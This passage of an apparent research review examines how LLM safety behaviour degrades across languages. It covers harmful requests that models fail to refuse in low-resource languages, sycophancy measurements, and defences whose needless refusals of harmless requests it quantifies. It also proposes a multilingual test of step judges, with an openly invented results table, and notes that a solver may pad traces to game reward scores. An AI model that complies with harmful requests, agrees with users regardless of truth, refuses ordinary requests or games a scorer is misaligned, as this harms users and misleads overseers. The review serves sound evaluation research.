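The direction of this result is plausible, but the design can't show how much of the drop comes from language. The English requests were direct, while the others were written natively and set in a cultural context. A program identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could miss a refusal in Yoruba. There were only 14 requests, so a single reply changes the rate by about 7 points.

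Faruna defines a summary measure, the share of English refusals lost in language $L$:

$$\text{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

For Igala this gives $1 - 35/90 \approx 0.61$. The paper instead reports 0.55, the difference between the two rates, and makes the same substitution for the other languages. A better test would use the same requests and framing in every language, and have native speakers classify the replies.

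### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Like refusal, resistance to sycophancy might fail to carry over between languages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six models and 38 languages in June that year. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and machine-translated them. Two bilingual volunteers per language checked translations.

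The models did not write replies. Each prompt came with two fixed ones, $y$, of which one agreed with the user and the other disagreed or refused. The researchers took the log-probability that the model gave to the whole reply after prompt $x$ and divided it by $N$, the number of tokens in the reply, so that longer replies were not at a disadvantage:

$$S = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{N}$$

The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply has the higher $S$. This design avoids the problem of garbled replies. The last column of the table covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that hardly appear in the data used to train models to follow instructions.

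| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Nearly absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The rate rose about as much on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. For Qwen 2.5, it rose 19.8 points on dangerous topics and 18.2 points on neutral ones between the first and last groups of languages.

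Shah and colleagues interpret the higher rates as more agreement with users. But most of the high rates are close to 50%, and a model that couldn't tell the two replies apart might choose each about half the time. Much of the rise may therefore come from models losing their preference for the better reply, rather than coming to prefer the worse one. Shah and colleagues also report rates above 70% on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which are harder to explain this way, though a consistent difference in wording between the translated replies could contribute.

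The researchers attribute the problem partly to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. General-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen tended to be more sycophantic in languages whose words break into more tokens. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, showed no increase in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil. The researchers call this causal evidence, but Sarvam-M also had more training data in those languages, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Their measure is also distorted for Khmer, Lao and Burmese because it counts tokens between spaces, and these languages don't normally put spaces between words.

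### Does the model fail to recognise harm, or fail to act on it?

The older explanation of the refusal gap is that models don't recognise harmful requests in languages they know poorly. Most of the studies in Lemofouet and colleagues' review blame uneven coverage in the original training text. Yang and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They trained a small classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's middle layers, using only English, Chinese and Korean, and tested it in Swahili. Across different sizes of Qwen2.5, its accuracy rose with the model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili:

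$$\text{Acc}_{\text{harm}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\text{Acc}_{\text{general}}}\right)$$

The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.988$), but a curve with three adjustable constants can easily fit a few models from one family. The more useful result is that recognition improves quickly at first and then levels off, so weak understanding should matter most in the smallest models and the least-known languages.

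In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that the models they tested often recognise harm but don't act on it. They gave three models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of the harmless requests in the low-resource group.

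The researchers used prompts in ten high-resource languages to find a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They then scored requests in the other languages by how strongly each one produced this pattern. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was true even in some languages where the model refused few harmful requests.

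However, the scores were lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3. In English, harmful requests score 5 and harmless ones 1. In Swahili, they score 2 and −1. The scores separate the two kinds of request perfectly in both languages, but the model refuses neither in Swahili. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of fault in reward models, which ranked answers well but needed a different threshold for each language.

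Harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject, so this separation alone doesn't prove that the model has recognised harm. Strengthening the pattern inside the model raised refusals in many low-resource settings, which is better evidence. The lower-resource groups needed a larger boost before refusals peaked.

The results may still have other causes. Aziz and colleagues' best defence, described below, boosts the pattern whenever a classifier judges a request harmful. The classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful requests that Gemma still failed to refuse, but only 32.2% of those that Qwen2.5-7B still failed to refuse, so most of Qwen2.5-7B's remaining failures came after the boost. A judge that checks only for refusals counts garbled text as a non-refusal, and Qin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B often garbles Swahili. Some of these "action failures" may therefore be failures to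 write coherent text. The low refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't rule this out, since a model that replied to everything with nonsense would refuse nothing.

All of these causes seem to be real, and they need different fixes. A tester can tell them apart by checking whether the model can explain the request in English, whether its internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests, and whether it can write a coherent refusal in the language of the request.

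### When English training does carry over

The main counter-evidence concerns toxic language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. The models then continued each prompt 25 times, with prompts in 17 languages. The toxicity rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

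| Model | Before | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The drops in the larger models may be smaller because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of those models' weights. Every model's text became somewhat less fluent.

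Li and colleagues found that the same internal units promote toxic words in several languages, and that English training makes those units less active. Avoiding toxic words is also simpler than refusing, because the model doesn't have to work out what the user intends or compose a refusal. Li and colleagues contrast their result with the limited transfer that earlier studies found for refusals.

The researchers tested only languages that their toxicity detector supported, which leaves out Swahili and most other low-resource languages. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was better in languages where the model more reliably matched sentences with their English translations, so transfer could be much weaker in a language the model handles poorly.

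Later results suggest that refusal training can carry over to low-resource languages too, but not reliably. Yang and colleagues trained two models only in English, Chinese and Korean. KTO, one of the methods they compared, is like DPO but learns from single responses marked good or bad. These are the failure rates on MultiJail:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, English | Bengali | Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Bengali | Swahili |
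|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13% | 39% | 46% | 4% | 27% | 56% |
| DPO | 1% | 15% | 19% | 2% | 15% | 47% |
| KTO | 1% | 9% | 19% | 0% | 11% | 57% |
| LASA | 0% | 5% | 8% | 0% | 5% | 13% |

Each of the two standard methods cut Llama's failures in Swahili by more than half but hardly changed Qwen's. Whether English safety training transfers therefore depends on the model.

### Remedies and what they cost

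LASA, the last row of the table, adds a small classifier that uses activations from the model's middle layers to predict whether a request is harmful. The model receives this prediction before it replies. The classifier's training data was also only in English, Chinese and Korean. Yang and colleagues report that average scores on general tests stayed the same or rose slightly.

Qin and colleagues use two copies of the same model as student and teacher, as in the maths method for African languages described earlier. The student receives only the request in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English, and the student learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. They trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Llama-3's failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, although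 neither language was in the training data. With DPO, the Swahili rate was still 53.3%.

Safety training can lower a model's failure rate while seriously damaging its general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies lowered Llama-3's average failure rate from 21.2% to 8.5%, but it also lowered the model's score on a general four-option exam from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Self-distillation left the exam score unchanged at 48.2%. The exam doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

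Aziz and colleagues measured needless refusals directly. Their defence, which they call a gate, uses a classifier to label each request harmful or harmless. It then makes the model more likely to refuse requests labelled harmful and less likely to refuse the others, without retraining the model. They compared it with two earlier methods of this kind, CAST and AdaSteer. The table shows refusal rates averaged over three models and six low-resource languages. In the last three rows, each method used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

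| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |
| Gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Gate, with target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

AdaSteer refused more harmful requests than CAST, but it also refused more than half of the harmless ones. The gate did worse in some cases than its average suggests. Without it, Qwen2.5-7B refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba requests and 43.5% of harmful ones, and the gate raised these rates to 48.6% and 87.2%. The gate lowered Llama's average difference from 26.6 to 19.0 points without target-language examples, but raised it to 41.5 with them.

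Even a small rise in needless refusals can affect many users, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At the average rates in the table, the gate with target-language examples would refuse about 23 more harmful requests and 287 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the 23 answers would have been.

These studies used different models and counted failures differently, so their figures cannot be used to rank the remedies. Self-distillation and LASA require training the model, while the gate requires access to its internal activity. A developer without that access could translate each request into English and run an English safety classifier on it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this approach detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.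 The approach depends on the translation preserving the harmful meaning, which is least certain in the languages where the approach is most needed.

Fine-tuning a model on a new language can also weaken its refusals, even when all the data is harmless (Upadhayay and Behzadan, cited in the review). A developer who trains a model to reason in Swahili should therefore retest its refusals afterwards in both English and Swahili.

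## A test of an English-trained step judge, from data to decision

Nobody seems to have reported how often an English-trained step judge finds the first wrong step in other languages. *ProcessBench* measures this ability in English. The test proposed below would extend this measurement to a second language, with Swahili as the example. Researchers have used most of the test's parts separately, but apparently never together.

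### How ProcessBench labels errors

The solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve open models, which answered questions from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. Only the earliest wrong step counts, because the correctness of later steps is often debatable. If step 3 finds $x = 2$ when $x$ should be 3, step 4 may apply valid algebra to the wrong number.

Models divide their solutions into steps very differently, so the researchers had another model redivide each one into logically complete steps. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first error, with a reference solution to consult. Three people marked each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The researchers kept a solution only if three people agreed, which removed about 30% of them. Even among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three people had all agreed on only 67% for GSM8K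 and 48% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The benchmark therefore probably leaves out many of the most ambiguous errors.

The markers found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, and in 51.8% of such solutions from Omni-MATH. The choice of questions matters because 200 of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions also have a wrong answer, so a judge could tell flawed solutions from sound ones just by solving the problem, though it would still have to locate the error.

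In the original tests, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic labels had an average $F_1$ of 31.5, one trained on PRM800K's human labels had 56.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted as a judge, had 87.9. *GPRM* (2026) reports an average of 65.2 for R-PRM, a 7-billion-parameter scorer. On Omni-MATH, R-PRM finds 40.1% of the errors and accepts 75.5% of the correct solutions. A judge that misses most errors in English needs to be improved in English before it is tested in Swahili.

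### The nearest tests in other languages

No multilingual version of ProcessBench seems to exist. The closest dataset is from *MathMist* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2025), which provides three flawed solutions, in both Bangla and English, to each of 1,445 Bangladeshi textbook problems. The two versions have the same types of error in the same places, and subject experts checked them. The researchers planted these errors, so the dataset can't show whether a judge catches the mistakes that models make when they reason in Bangla.

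Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested LLM judges on problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They took 720 solutions with correct answers, edited each in four ways and asked three judges whether the reasoning was acceptable. These are the acceptance rates for the original solutions and three of the edits:

| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill 8B |
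|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed mid-trace | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference. The two larger judges mostly rejected wrong answers, but were more lenient when the wrong answer appeared consistently throughout the trace. The researchers did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, so some of these edits may have been harmless.

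On the same 30 competition problems in three languages, acceptance rates in Turkish and Portuguese were at most 6.3 points below those in English. However, the traces for these problems were mostly in English or a mixture of languages, so the study provides little evidence about judging Turkish reasoning. It does show that a test of step judges should include traces with a wrong step but a right answer, and report the results for them separately.

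### Building the four sets

The tester first has several models answer the same questions in English and in Swahili. In this test, a native trace is one that a model wrote directly in the language, not a translated one. A language detector confirms each trace's language. The questions should be moderately difficult, because very easy ones produce few English errors and very hard ones produce Swahili traces that are mostly loops.

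Two bilingual annotators then independently mark the first wrong step in each trace. The annotation form in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) is a useful model because it includes a "borderline" option and records the annotator's confidence. A third person can settle disagreements. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether judges spot cultural errors, uses a stricter rule and keeps an error only if every human validator agrees. Under either rule, the tester needs to report the share of discarded traces for each language. If 10% of the English traces and 40% of the Swahili ones are discarded, the remaining Swahili errors will be unusually clear.

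Using a model for this labelling could hide the gap the test is meant to measure. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, checked an automatic judge against human reviewers on multiple-choice answers. The judge accepted 66.0% of the answers, while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. With the judge's labels, the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions would have been 3.8 points instead of 19.8.

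Next, the tester translates each set into the other language, including the questions. An annotator who has not seen the original then marks the first wrong step in the translation, because the translator may have corrected the original error. *EST-PRM* (2026) includes a similar check after altering English traces and discards those whose labels no longer fit. Repairing the translation is better here, because translators are probably more likely to correct subtle errors than obvious ones, so discarding the affected traces would make the test easier. *Skill Issue* (2026) reports that in the weakest languages even checks by two models became uncertain, which left review by native speakers as the only remedy.

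Finally, the step judge scores all four sets. Its prediction is the first step that scores below a threshold, as in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of errors in very hard maths. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets this threshold at 0.5. The tester should choose the threshold on separate English traces and use it for all four sets. The tester should then repeat the scoring with a threshold fitted to separate traces of each kind.

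If the judge is an LLM, the tester should also keep its instructions in one language, because Yeom and colleagues found that changing only the language of the instructions altered the calibration error by up to 0.04 on identical answers. The tester should also give the judge enough tokens to finish. In some of Taşaltı and colleagues' tests, the judge Gemma 4 hit its token limit on 33% to 54% of judgments, usually before giving a verdict. The tester should count unfinished judgments separately from acceptances and rejections.

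### What each comparison isolates

Count a verdict as right if the judge names the exact first wrong step or passes a trace with no errors. Let $A$ be the share of right verdicts. Its first subscript is the language in which a model wrote the trace, and its second is the language in which the judge reads it:

| | Judge reads English | Judge reads Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Trace written in English | $A_{EE}$ | $A_{ES}$ |
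| Trace written in Swahili | $A_{SE}$ | $A_{SS}$ |

$A_{EE}$ and $A_{ES}$ cover the same traces with the same errors, so the drop between them suggests that the judge is weaker in Swahili or that translation damaged the traces, for example through awkward wording. $A_{ES}$ and $A_{SS}$ both use Swahili text, so a further drop between them suggests that the traces contain different kinds of error. Longer traces could also cause this further drop, so the tester should compare traces with similar numbers of steps.

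The fourth set helps to separate grasp from translation damage. Suppose that reading Swahili costs the judge $g$ points, that translation costs $d$ points in either direction, and that the errors in Swahili-written traces cost $k$ points. If these costs simply add up, then

$$A_{EE} - A_{ES} = g + d, \qquad A_{SE} - A_{SS} = g - d$$

so half the sum of these two differences is $g$, and half the gap between them is $d$. The cost of different errors is

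$$k = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{EE} - A_{SE}) + (A_{ES} - A_{SS})\big]$$

Translation into Swahili probably does more damage than translation into English, so these are rough estimates. If translation into English did no damage, $A_{SE} - A_{SS}$ alone would equal $g$.

### How many traces the test needs

The first comparison is paired, since the judge sees each trace in both languages. McNemar's test suits this case because it uses only the traces that the judge gets right in one language and wrong in the other. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) applies it to models that reason in English and then in the language of the question, and finds significant losses in Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo and Amharic but not in Chinese.

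Let $\delta$ be the drop to be detected and $\psi$ the share of pairs with one right and one wrong verdict. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\psi = 0.20$, this is $(0.877 + 0.374)^2 / 0.0025$, or about 625 pairs. Among those pairs, the judge would be right only in English on about 78 traces and only in Swahili on about 47. Detecting a 10-point drop would take about 155 pairs, and a 3-point drop about 1,740. If only 10% of the verdicts differed, 312 pairs would be enough to detect a 5-point drop.

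The comparison between native and translated traces needs a separate calculation because the two sets contain different traces. If they are treated as independent samples, detecting a 5-point drop from 66% to 61% requires about 1,450 traces in each set. With 700 in each, the test has nearly an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point drop.

The tester has to collect 1,000 traces per language to keep 700 after losing 30%. Two annotators would then make 4,000 markings of the originals, and checking 1,400 translations once each brings the total to 5,400. At an assumed five minutes each, this takes 450 hours, not counting third opinions. For comparison, *Hard2Verify* took over 500 hours of human labour.

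### An invented result

All the numbers in this table are made up. Each set has 350 traces with an error and 350 without. The last row uses unrepaired machine translations and compares verdicts with the labels of the original Swahili traces.

| Written in | Judged in | Errors found | Correct traces passed | Right verdicts | $F_1$ | Right verdicts, refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
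| English | English | 60% | 84% | 72% | 70.0 | 72% |
| English | Swahili | 50% | 82% | 66% | 62.1 | 68% |
| Swahili | Swahili | 36% | 82% | 59% | 50.0 | 61% |
| Swahili | English, repaired translation | 42% | 80% | 61% | 55.1 | 62% |
| Swahili | English, raw translation | 38% | 80% | 59% | 51.5 | 60% |

The judge loses 13 points between native English and native Swahili traces. The formulas give $g = 4$, $d = 2$ and $k = 9$, so most of the loss comes from the kinds of errors models make in Swahili. If 20% of the paired verdicts differ, the 95% intervals are roughly 2 to 6 points for $g$ and 5 to 13 for $k$, and the interval for $d$ includes zero.

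Nearly all of the loss is in finding errors, since the judge still passes 82% of the correct Swahili traces. When the judge misses an error, it may have accepted the whole trace or flagged the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats choosing the wrong step as a separate mistake from rejecting a correct solution, and the tester should report it separately too. *C2-Faith* (2026) finds that judges often locate an error roughly but miss the exact step. A judge that is off by one step may still help a person checking the trace.

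To see whether the kinds of error explain the loss, the tester can sort them as Barua and colleagues did, with a model choosing the categories and native speakers checking a sample. Suppose the judge finds 70% of wrong calculations and 20% of skipped facts when it reads English. If wrong calculations make up 80% of the errors in English-written traces and 44% in Swahili-written ones, and the rest are skipped facts, the judge will find 60% of the errors in the English-written traces and 42% in the Swahili-written ones. The mix of errors would explain the entire difference between the first and fourth rows.

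### Adding a training arm

The four sets show where an existing judge fails. Finding out whether native labels would improve it requires training new ones. The tester takes one base model and trains four scorers on the same number of labelled steps:

- English labels on English traces
- the same examples translated into Swahili, with their labels rechecked
- native labels on Swahili traces
- half English and half native Swahili

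Wang and colleagues did not have either of the last two kinds of scorer. Comparing the second scorer with the third shows whether the benefit comes from seeing Swahili text or from seeing the errors models make in Swahili. Each scorer needs at least three training runs because Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the random seed alone can change the result.

People should write the native labels, because in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, a scorer trained on automatically generated labels has a very low $F_1$ on ProcessBench. The English labels should come from the same annotators following the same instructions, even though PRM800K's English labels are free. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of language with differences in labelling.

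The tester then trains a copy of the same solver with each scorer and measures three things in both languages. The first is the solver's accuracy. The answer checker must accept local number formats and scripts, because *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) found that exact matching wrongly rejects correct answers at rates that vary by language. The second is the share of first wrong steps that the scorer accepts, both in the native test sets and in new traces from the trained solver. People have to mark the new traces. The third is faithfulness, measured by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

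Best-of-N selection could replace training the solver and would take less computation, but it may not reveal differences between the scorers. Son and colleagues found that methods that use more computation on each answer, including selection by a reward model, improved scores outside English by an average of only 1.94 points.

The three results may conflict. If the scorer trained on native labels raises accuracy no more than the English-trained one but accepts far fewer wrong steps, it is still the better choice for a tutor or a monitor. If accuracy rises while faithfulness falls, the solver may be padding its traces to get higher scores.

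### Choosing between the four options

Before the test, the operator should decide how large a loss is acceptable, say 5 points, and what share of wrong steps the judge may accept.

Using the judge unchanged is reasonable if the whole confidence interval for $A_{EE} - A_{SS}$ lies below the acceptable loss. A "not significant" result is not enough, because a small test can miss a large loss. With 700 traces in each set, the interval extends almost 5 points either side of the estimate, so even a measured loss of zero would only just pass. This option requires no work beyond the test. It can fail when the operator switches to a new solver or subject, because the traces will then contain different errors.

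Recalibration means giving the judge a new threshold for Swahili, and it makes sense if the new threshold recovers most of the loss. Typically, the judge then finds fewer errors but passes more correct traces than in English, which suggests it has become more lenient overall, or the reverse, which suggests it has become stricter. Refitting the threshold takes perhaps 200 labelled Swahili traces that are not in the test. In the invented table, it recovers only 2 of the 13 points. No threshold can help where the judge scores a wrong step above the correct ones, and a threshold that catches more errors usually rejects more correct traces too.

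Translating traces into English before judging is worthwhile if raw machine translation clearly beats judging the Swahili directly. It requires no new labels, but the operator has to pay to translate every trace. In the table, repaired translations add 2 points and raw ones add nothing, which would happen if the translator corrected some of the wrong steps.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that this option works best in the languages that need it least. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that a judge gave similar scores to original answers and their English translations in high- and medium-resource languages, with somewhat larger differences in Zulu. Mehrabi and colleagues compared prompting strategies and found that Trans-Eval had the lowest average correlation with human ratings, at 0.321 against 0.483 for the best. That result may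 not apply to maths, because two of the three sets of ratings concerned translation quality, which a further translation could easily obscure.

When $k$ is large, as in the invented table, the remaining option is to collect native labels, provided the training arm shows that they help. If translated labels help as much, they are the cheaper choice. Labelling 5,000 Swahili traces once each would take about 420 hours at five minutes per trace, and the annotators need to be good at both Swahili and mathematics. The labels also go out of date, because they describe the mistakes of the models that wrote the traces. A solver that has learned to reason better in Swahili will make different mistakes, so the operator should label a fresh sample of its traces and rerun the native part of the test.
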